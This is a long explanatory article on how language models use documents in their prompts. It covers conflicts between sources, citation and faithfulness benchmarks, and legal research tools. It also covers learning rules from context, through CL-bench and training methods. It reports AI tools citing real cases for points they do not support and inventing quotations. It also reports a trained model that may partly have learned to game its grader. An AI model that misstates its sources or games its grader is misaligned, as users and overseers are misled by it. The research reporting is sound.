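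When the prompt already contained a document supporting each side, models needed more evidence to change their answers, and repetition had less effect. Only Llama, the largest of the four models whose size is known, consistently gave more weight to different documents. All the models were more likely to keep their initial answer when the document supporting it came first, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B. The difference was small, at 3.5% for Llama-3.1-70B.

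Naphade also concludes that larger models change less in response to evidence. In a curve fitted to ten models, evidence shifts the probability of "yes" by 0.18 at 1 billion weights and by about 0.12 at 70 billion. The results scatter widely around the curve, so size only weakly predicts how much a model will change.

Asking the model which document mattered most doesn't help much. In a test of 200 questions, Llama correctly identified the document whose removal most changed its answer only 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents. Removing duplicates before prompting the model is a more dependable way to reduce the effect of repetition.

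### Documents that were once correct

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influenced models' answers least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted this resistance better than the subject's popularity did. This is inconvenient because new documents are most needed for facts that change.

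But a newer document doesn't always make an older one wrong. A customs rule from 2015 may still decide a question about goods imported in 2016. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a benchmark called TIDE from 644 official customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. It has 3,050 questions, many of which require the model to find the version in force on a particular date. The table gives the best score that any of nine models achieved on four of the eight tasks:

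| Task | Closed-book | Retrieved clauses | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the rule in force on a date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Work out the date first ("three years later") | 12.4 | 48.0 | 68.0 |
| Put changes in order | 27.1 | 31.4 | 66.7 |
| Ignore a false statement about the version | 7.9 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Search helped least with putting changes in chronological order, because the retriever matched documents by meaning, ignored their dates, and could miss part of the history. Developers can reduce this problem by filtering documents by date and including the dates in the prompt.

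The paper's summary attributes some of the failures to models following their memory over the official text. In the hardest task, however, the conflict is between a false statement and the official documents, both of which are in the prompt. An answer needs both the right dates and the right meaning to be scored as correct, and the score doesn't show how often a model repeated the false statement. Still, supplying the official text didn't solve the problem.

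When given retrieved clauses, models flagged an average of 94% of altered statements as wrong but identified the altered detail in only 58%.

### Should the document win?

When T5 answered "Germany" despite the altered passage about Taiwan, Longpre and colleagues counted it as a failure to use the document. Lai and Huang's scoring would count the same answer as a success, because it rewards the true answer whatever the passage contains.

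The model should follow the document over its training when the document is a contract. If a lease sets a notice period of 60 days, a tenant needs that figure even if the model learned that 30 is usual. The same applies to the rulebook of an invented game, where real-world knowledge is irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues make a similar case for tasks that extract information from a text. An answer taken only from the document is also easier to check than one that mixes in facts the model learned in training.

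A model's resistance to a document that contradicts its training is appropriate when the document is an unreliable web page. Pham Van and Tran recall that in May 2024 a search engine showed users answers that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock a day. The answers accurately reflected their sources, which were a joke on a forum and a satirical article.

A prompt can instruct a model to rely on either the document or its own knowledge, but models don't follow such instructions reliably. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models followed a false sentence in the document almost every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

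The instruction hierarchy doesn't resolve conflicts between a document and the model's training, because a wrong date on a web page isn't an instruction. The person writing the prompt usually has more information about the documents than the model does, and can state whether they are the final authority or search results that may contain errors.

If neither source is clearly better, the model can report both answers, for instance that the web page gives Batumi but the model's own knowledge suggests Tbilisi. Pham Van and Tran's system keeps both answers before choosing one. Most tests of conflict give no credit for reporting both, and Lai and Huang's prompts prevent it by asking for only the final answer.

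## Does a written answer stay within its documents?

In most tests of conflicting documents, the answer is a name or a number. A summary or an explanation has several sentences, and any of them may contain a claim that the documents don't support.

An answer is faithful if the supplied documents support every claim in it, even if the documents are wrong. For example, if a passage wrongly names Batumi as the host of the 2017 Chess World Cup, the answer "Batumi" is still faithful. If the passage says only that Aronian won the contest in Tbilisi, the answer "Aronian beat Ding Liren in the final" is true but unfaithful, because the opponent's name must have come from the model's weights, and a reader who has only the documents can't check it.

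### Checking an answer claim by claim

To measure faithfulness, people or a judging model split the answer into claims and compare each one with the documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for a judging model to do this sentence by sentence. In the prompt's example, the document says that apples are red and bananas are yellow. It supports "Apples are red", contradicts "Bananas are green" and has no information on whether bananas are cheaper than apples, while "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

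Some researchers report the share of claims that the documents support. Others count an answer as faithful only if the documents support every claim, which makes long answers look worse. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 10 claims has an 82% chance of counting as faithful, and one with 30 claims has a 55% chance.

Many systems also cite passages after each sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined two scores for these citations in a benchmark called ALCE:

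- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that do some work. A citation counts if its sentence has full support and the citation isn't irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can support it without this one.

Suppose the prompt contains the two chess passages from earlier and a third, which says that Khanty-Mansiysk hosted the 2010 Chess Olympiad. The model writes three sentences:

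| Sentence | Cites passages | Full support | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aronian won the 2017 World Cup in Tbilisi. | 1 and 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Aronian's first World Cup win came twelve years earlier, in 2005. | 1 and 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Aronian beat Ding Liren in the 2017 final. | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |

```
citation recall    = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67
citation precision = (1 + 2 + 0) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.60
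```

Passage 3 adds nothing to the first sentence. The second sentence needs both of its passages, one for each date. The third sentence is true, but Passage 1 doesn't name the losing finalist.

A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top passage and citing it. ALCE therefore also measures whether the answer is correct and fluent.

### From ALCE to FACTS Grounding

ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The basic prompt contains two worked examples and a few 100-word passages, and a model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another checks the citations. These are results for ASQA, whose ambiguous questions each need several short answers. "Correctness" is the share of those short answers that appeared in the output:

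| Method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| ChatGPT closed-book, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The closed-book answers were almost as correct as the others, but the passages a program found for them afterwards supported only about a quarter of their sentences. On ELI5, whose questions need long explanations, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. Later open-weight models had the same problem. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a citation recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1 for Llama-3.1-70B on ALCE.

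FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, doesn't require citations. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and go up to 32,000. An answer fails if any claim in it lacks support. It also fails if all three judging models rate it as not properly addressing the request, for instance if the request is to explain why revenue fell and the answer is only that the company "faced challenges".

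The best of the first nine models, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6% in January 2025. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published results for newer models on the same prompts with new judges. The table compares them with scores on questions that need web search:

| Model | FACTS Grounding | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
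| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

The lower top score doesn't show that models got worse, because the judges changed too. But even the best model failed on about a quarter of the prompts. A model that finds facts well can still be bad at staying within a document. For example, OpenAI's o3 did better with search than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored less than half as high on grounding.

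### How reliable are the judges?

Jacovi and colleagues compared their original judges with people on about 400 answers, of which roughly one in seven was unfaithful. They tried seven prompts per judge and kept the one that agreed best with people:

| Judge | Unfaithful answers it passed | Faithful answers it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

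These errors distort the scores in a predictable way. If t is the true share of faithful answers, u the share of unfaithful answers that the judge passes and f the share of faithful answers that it fails, the expected score is:

```
score = t · (1 − f) + (1 − t) · u
```

A model that is faithful 80% of the time would score 87 with Gemini as the judge and 73 with GPT-4o. Its average over all three judges would be 80, which happens to be right. A model that is faithful half the time would average 67, so the benchmark would show a gap of 13 points between the two models when the true gap is 30. This assumes that each judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's answers, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

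The judge's prompt also matters a great deal. With one template, GPT-4o passed 98% of the unfaithful answers. With another that included a double check, it passed only 18% of them but failed 39% of the faithful answers. Judges also rated their own model's answers 3.23% higher on average. Using three judges reduces that bias but can't remove leniency that all three share. Cheng and colleagues describe their new judges as significantly improved, so these error rates apply only to the first version of the benchmark.

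### When the documents don't contain the answer

A model may also write an unsupported answer because the documents don't contain a supported one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated these cases from failures to read the documents. A prompt has sufficient context if its documents allow a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

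The label doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, so a deployed system can compute it for each new question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. The researchers then used it to sort prompts from three datasets by whether their context was sufficient, and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each group. In MuSiQue, one of the datasets, 55.4% of the prompts had insufficient context.

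With sufficient context, the larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) usually did well, but when they failed, they gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. With insufficient context, abstentions and wrong answers both became more common, though 35% to 62% of the answers were still right. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, the documents supplied a missing link, the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or the label was wrong.

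Adding documents made all three models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this drop is desirable, because some of the documents contained the answer, but that can't explain all of Gemini's drop. If about 55% of the prompts were insufficient, as on MuSiQue, Gemini declined at most a third of those (18.6 / 55.4), although it had declined every question without documents. So insufficient documents probably made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The evidence for GPT-4o is much weaker.

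Newer models differ widely in how they handle a failed search. These results come from FACTS Search, with the wrong answers calculated from the other two figures:

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Declined, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 70% |
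| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 31.7 | 10% |

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers is 10.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, and its share of wrong answers is 1.9 points higher. Claude is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The table doesn't isolate the effect of insufficient documents, because a model can also find the right documents and misread them.

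### A test of legal research tools

In law, an unsupported claim can end up in a court filing. Legal publishers sold retrieval as the solution, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that promise with 202 questions that they had publicly registered beforehand. There were 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or period, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise.

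The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They labeled an answer "incomplete" if it was a refusal or gave no sources for key claims. A separate grader agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
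| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. Practical Law's hallucination rate looks as low as Lexis's only because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, about 45% of Practical Law's contained a hallucination, compared with 21% of Lexis's.

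Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis made errors at the same rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. Length may explain about half of the gap between them.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as holding the opposite of what it held. Lexis presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

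These rates combine search errors with writing errors. An answer that accurately summarizes an overruled case is faithful to its document, but the study counts it as a hallucination. That is the right standard for a lawyer, who needs current law.

Both vendors objected to the study. Its first version tested Practical Law but not Westlaw's main research tool, and Thomson Reuters, which owns both, said that Practical Law wasn't meant for such questions. The researchers had asked three times for access to the main tool without success. When the company granted access, that tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis said that it had found far fewer hallucinations in its own analysis, that the study defined hallucination broadly and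 that the company had since upgraded the product, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

The objection about question types is reasonable, since a different mix would give a different rate. But the tools also hallucinated many times on general research questions, which are their main use. The dispute over the definition matters less to a lawyer, who can't rely on a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for.

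The closest later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covers other products. It put 200 US legal questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four were between 78% and 81% accurate and scored higher overall than lawyers working without AI. The specialist tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on source quality. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis appears in the results. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the industry as a whole performs.

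The products that Magesh and colleagues tested are now old, but the problem remains. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court criticized a lawyer in April 2026 for briefs prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. The briefs cited real cases, but some of the quotations were false.

### What a prompt can do about it

FACTS Grounding always includes an instruction to use only the provided documents, so its scores show how often answers still go beyond them, but not how much the instruction helps.

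Allowing a model to abstain can have a large effect, as it did in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. But the model may also decline questions it could have answered, as happened in Lai and Huang's tests.

Joren and colleagues added a filter after the model without changing the prompt. The filter combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate that its answer is right, and withholds answers that score below a chosen threshold. Among the questions still answered, the share of right answers rose by between 2% and 10%. Fine-tuning models on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well, and the tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

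Checking the draft improves citations more reliably than the text. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) added a refining step to few-shot prompts for seven models. By ALCE's measures, citation precision rose by 9 to 28 points. Citation recall rose by about 12 points for the two Llama-2 models, but by less than 2 points or not at all for three of the others. This suggests the step mostly removed bad citations and often left unsupported sentences in place.

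Gao and colleagues improved ChatGPT's citations by having it write four answers to each ASQA question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall. Recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 and precision from 72.5 to 81.6, while correctness stayed the same. Using the same score to choose and grade the answers exaggerates the gain, but human raters also found the citations better. The method requires four runs per question and a separate checking model, so it goes beyond prompting.

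**Requiring quotations** has less evidence to support it. In the closest test in ALCE, ChatGPT received extracts from ten passages instead of the full text of five. Correctness rose by 1 point, but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 65.3, perhaps because the extracts left out necessary context. The practical advantage of quotations is that ordinary code can check whether they appear in the source. This check would catch false quotations like those in *Farris*, but not a genuine passage used misleadingly. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real decision that discusses it, but the court struck the law down in that decision.

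## Can a model learn new rules from a document and apply them?

Some documents contain rules that the reader has to apply. Suppose a prompt gives the rules of an invented chess tournament, in which a win earns three points, a draw earns one, and a win with the black pieces earns an extra point. The model can look up how many points a draw earns, but to work out who finished first it has to apply the rules to every game, because no passage contains the answer.

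| Player | Results | Ordinary chess scoring | Tournament rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two wins with White, one draw | 2.5 | 7 |
| B | Two wins with Black, one loss | 2 | 8 |

A model that uses the scoring system it knows from training will pick the wrong winner. Learning the new system from the document and applying it is context learning. A harder version would leave out the rules and provide only past games with their totals, so the model would have to work out the scoring first.

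*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of skill in using documents with images. At the first level, the model finds and combines evidence, for instance on a subway map. At the second, it applies a familiar method to new facts, such as calculating a company's return on equity from its financial report. At the third, it must learn something new from the document, such as a rule system. The best of six models scored only 0.28 out of 1 overall. One model did best at the first and third levels and another at the second, so skill at one level doesn't guarantee skill at the next.

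### CL-bench

In February 2026, Dou and colleagues published CL-bench, the main test of context learning from text. Specialists wrote 500 contexts (the material placed in the prompt), 1,899 tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers. They spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep models from answering from memory, they invented material, altered real material, or chose obscure and very recent sources. The prompts average 10,400 tokens. About half the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

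GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria. These are the percentages of tasks solved by five of the ten models:

| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
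| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

The ten models averaged 17.2%. When the researchers removed the context, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

Models averaged about 12% in the last category, which includes tasks that require finding a law in a set of measurements. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to induce laws from data than to apply rules they have been given. But on experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both above their overall scores. The low average comes from observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and from simulated environments, where most models solved less than 11%.

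Performance also depends on the form of the rules. Every model solved more than 29% of tasks that required applying laws and regulations, but most solved less than 15% of those with new mathematical systems. Models did much worse on legal advice than on regulations, by more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. Giving advice requires models to weigh evidence and decide which principles matter, as well as look up and apply rules.

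### A drone delivery that passed two of four criteria

One CL-bench context is the manual for an invented drone delivery system. The model has to turn an operator's requests into pseudocode (simplified code), using only functions in the manual. In one request, the operator wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called `force_launch_override()`, which doesn't exist.

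Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use that function and offered a safer procedure. But it left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the manual requires before a flight, and never entered the drone's number or destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, so the task counted as unsolved.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. An answer could have several:

- **Context ignored** (55% to 66% of failures, depending on the model). The answer left out relevant information, as Gemini's did with the airspace request.
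- **Context misused** (60% to 66%). The model used the information but misinterpreted or misapplied it.
- **Wrong format** (33% to 46%).
- **Refusal** (at most 3.3%), usually because the model wrongly claimed that it lacked information.

Models with higher scores tended to ignore less of the context, but they misused it about as often as the others did.

More reasoning before the answer helped only a little. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%. For GPT-5.2, the extra reasoning made little difference or lowered the score in several subcategories.

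### What does a score of 23.7% mean?

A CL-bench task has 16.6 criteria on average. If every criterion were equally hard, and passing one had no bearing on passing another, the chance p of passing each would be:

```
p^16.6 = 0.237

p = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.92
```

A model could therefore meet 92% of the criteria and still solve fewer than a quarter of the tasks. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, met only 76.0% of the criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. If its errors were independent, a 76% pass rate would mean solving only about 1% of tasks, so the errors must be concentrated in some answers.

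Zhong and colleagues' figures don't fully support their description of most failures as near misses. In 281 of roughly 1,470 failed tasks, the answer missed only one criterion. The average failed answer missed about five. Allowing one miss would raise the score from 22.6% to about 37%.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *Shapley Context Pruning* that GPT-5.4 solved 14.57% of the tasks with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 3.73% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. But when Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with three other judges on 500 tasks in *Compile, Don't Memorize*, they found it the strictest of the four.

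In checks by Dou and colleagues, two other judges agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time, and so did people who reviewed 100 graded answers. But judges can agree on most answers and still produce very different scores, because most answers fail. For example, if one judge passes 14.57% of the answers and another passes 3.73%, they could still agree on as many as 89% of them.

Other benchmarks that use criteria have the same problem. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges graded identical answers from 14 models, and the average score ranged from 61.2% to 68.1% depending on the judge. Scores from different judges therefore shouldn't be compared.

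CL-bench also has no human baseline. One would be hard to obtain because the specialists who wrote the material already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to understand it. Without a baseline, we can't tell how far a score of 23.7% is from what skilled readers would achieve, since they might meet every criterion on 90% of the tasks or on only 40%.

### How new is the material?

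A rough audit in *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classed 277 of the 500 contexts (55.4%) as public documents, 36 as altered public documents, 184 as fictional and 3 as unclear. By the same audit, 44% of the tasks were based on public documents.

A model doesn't necessarily remember a public document, and Dou and colleagues deliberately included obscure and recent sources. Still, their test without the document is weak evidence that the material is new to the model, which might remember most of a document and fail every task because of a missing detail or a required format. Comparing the share of criteria passed with and without the document would be more informative.

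The audit found no sign that memory inflates the scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, solved 9.0% of the tasks based on public documents and 17.5% of the rest. If it had relied on memory, it should have scored higher on the tasks based on public documents, unless those tasks were harder.

### Everyday records and newer models

*CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same research group, replaces manuals and rulebooks with group chats, personal notes, bank statements and exercise logs. It has 405 tasks, graded in the same way. GPT-5.4 did best of the ten models, solving 19.3% of the tasks with the context and 1.7% without it. The average across the ten models, with the context, was 13.8%.

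In one task, three people called Alice, Brenda and Clara answer questions together in a chat channel. Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed Alice was the senior member because she had created the channel and set its rules, but Clara made the final decisions. In group conversations, the most common mistakes were about who had authority.

These tasks mostly require familiar kinds of reasoning about new and messy facts, so they are closer to the second level of *CLBench-V* than to the third. The errors differ as a result, with models misusing the context in 76% to 84% of failures and ignoring part of it in 35% to 45%. The models usually noticed the relevant messages but drew the wrong conclusion.

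The strict scoring again hides a lot of partial success. If an answer had to meet only 60% of its criteria, GPT-5.4 would solve about 77% of the tasks. But its results also varied between attempts, and its score fell substantially when it had to succeed on all four attempts at a task.

The following table combines scores from several studies. The GPT-5.5 figure is from BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, a secondhand report on the *CL-bench Life* leaderboard.

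| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 27.6 | 21.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 16.9 |

GPT-5.4's CL-bench score comes from a test that didn't use its high reasoning setting, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Hy4-preview's scores also call for some caution because its developer, Tencent, helped create both benchmarks. Dou and colleagues could rule out a leak to an earlier Tencent model because they finished the data after its release, but that argument doesn't cover Hy4-preview, which came later. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the table already have successors, so today's best scores may be higher.

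### Listing the rules before answering

Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods that might help GPT-5.1 avoid overlooking rules in the prompt. Some retrieved or reorganized parts of the context, and others had the model criticize its own answer or check it against criteria it had written. GPT-5.1 scored 22.6% with the ordinary prompt and between 19.0% and 23.3% with the twelve methods.

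The paper describes these as tests on the full benchmark, but all twelve scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be with a sample of 300 tasks. A sample that small gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the tests could miss a modest benefit. The results do rule out a large improvement from most of these methods.

To explain the failures, Zhong and colleagues separated criteria about content, meaning the facts in the answer, from criteria about what they call specifications, meaning local rules for the answer's form, steps and checks. In one example, the user asks the model to record anomalies in a stream of events. A rule elsewhere in the 40,000-token context requires the exact label `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever an event number is missing. An answer that reports the gap but omits the label is wrong.

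At least 55.4% of the criteria were specifications, and 22.6% were about content. The researchers could trace 95.5% of the specifications to the task or its context, so very few were graders' hidden preferences. But a reader could infer only 23.3% of them from the user's question. This may be why retrieval didn't help, since a search based on the question finds passages about anomalies and can miss the rule about labels.

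Their own method runs the model four times:

1. The model reads the context and lists the requirements that the answer must meet.
2. It writes an answer with the list in the prompt.
3. It checks the answer against each item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever failed the check.

The researchers tested versions of this method with GPT-5.1 to see which parts mattered:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
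| Ordinary prompt | 22.6 |
| List, then answer | 26.1 |
| Answer, check and repair, without a list | 24.3 |
| All four steps | 28.1 |
| All four steps, but with the list made after the answer | 23.7 |
| All four steps, but with a list from another task | 22.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the list, which must fit the task and be ready before the model starts writing. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because the versions with a late or mismatched list also used several runs. The full method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by a similar amount, from 16.1% to 22.3%.

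Qi and colleagues used a related method, which they call context compilation. A model first converts the context into a structured record of its rules, exact terms and required output format. It then writes short programs to check the rules that a program can check. For each task, the model drafts an answer with the record as a checklist, and corrects the draft if the programs find at least two violations. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

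| Model | All tasks, ordinary | All tasks, compiled | Data and simulations, ordinary | Data and simulations, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4 | 21.4 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 4.5 |

Compilation clearly helped the first three models, but the smallest model's overall gain could easily be chance. It helped most where the context already had explicit rules, with scores on laws and regulations rising by 20 to 27 points. Scores on data and simulations fell for every model, which makes sense because a list of stated rules doesn't help much when the task is to discover an unstated one. The checklist also hurt performance on some open-ended tasks, where it led to tidy but narrow answers.

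The checklist again mattered more than the correction step. Kimi K2.5's score fell by 3.1 points without the checklist and by 1.3 without the corrections. The whole method used about three times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt.

Methods that shorten the context are a poor fit for these tasks. Qi and colleagues tested one that summarizes each page and looks up full pages when needed, and it scored below the ordinary prompt with all four models. Summaries tend to drop the exact terms that the criteria require. When Chen and colleagues removed about half of each context, GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, but four other models scored lower.

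These results suggest that a frozen model working from a long manual or policy should list the required format, exact terms, order of steps and exceptions before answering, then check its answer against that list. Du and colleagues' method of reciting the evidence first has a similar purpose, but a recitation guided by the question could miss rules not mentioned in the question.

### Training a model to use documents

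Even with the four-step method, GPT-5.1 failed almost 72% of the tasks. Its own list included 83% of the criteria it still failed and omitted only 15%. The model had usually found the requirement but not carried it out, which suggests a limit that better prompts can only partly overcome.

*Learning to Learn from Context* describes an attempt to change the model instead. The researchers wanted to train it on realistic documents, but a model may already remember public ones. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without being given the document. After the researchers changed the standard's names and numbers, the model's score without the document fell to nearly zero.

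They therefore had a language model rewrite 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and game manuals. It changed names and numbers, renumbered sections and shuffled lists. It also wrote up to three questions per document, each with at least seven criteria. A strong "teacher" model then answered every question twice, with and without the document. The researchers kept a question only if the answers met three conditions:

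```
share of criteria passed with the document      ≥ 0.60
share of criteria passed without the document   ≤ 0.30
difference between the two                      ≥ 0.40
```

The first condition checks that the document makes the question answerable, and the other two check that the document is necessary. About a third of the questions failed at first, and the researchers had the model rewrite each one based on why it was rejected. The final set had 9,625 examples.

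Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the student, first learned to imitate the teacher's reasoning and answers. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded its own answers according to the share of criteria they met. These are the percentages of tasks solved with an ordinary prompt:

| Stage | CL-bench | Public documents | Fictional or unclear | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.7 | 9.0 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
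| After imitation | 22.8 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 12.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 14.1 | 32.9 | 13.8 |

The student scored slightly higher than its teacher, Qwen3.8-2.4T, a far larger model that scored 23.9%. The gain was largest on fictional contexts, so it can't have come from remembering those documents. Imitation produced most of the gain, since reinforcement learning without it raised the score only to 16.9%. The score also rose as the researchers added examples, from 16.0% with the smallest set to 20.2% with 1,000 and 22.8% with all of them.

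Part of the improvement may come from learning what earns points on this kind of test. The training documents covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subcategories, and the reinforcement stage used the benchmark's own grading prompt. After that stage, the student's typical answer was 72% longer, and its answers more often failed criteria that prohibit invented content. But the training also raised scores on *CL-bench Life* and on IFBench, a separate test of following instructions, where the student went from 57.7 to 69.3.

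Some failures are due to the prompt, because GPT-5.1's solve rate rose 5.6 points when it had to list the requirements first. The larger limit seems to be the model's ability to apply many new rules at once, which depends on its weights. Model size can't fully explain this limit, since training raised a fairly small model's score by 11 points without making it larger. Neither prompting nor training brought any model above 30%. The training study used ordinary prompts, so the two gains might add up or largely overlap.

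The student learned a way of using documents, and the rewritten names and numbers would have been useless as facts. The student's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, barely changed, from 20.9 before training to 20.4 after.

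## Does a model generalize better from a document in its prompt or from training on it?

A developer can also fine-tune a model on a document's text. This training changes the weights once, and the model then answers questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

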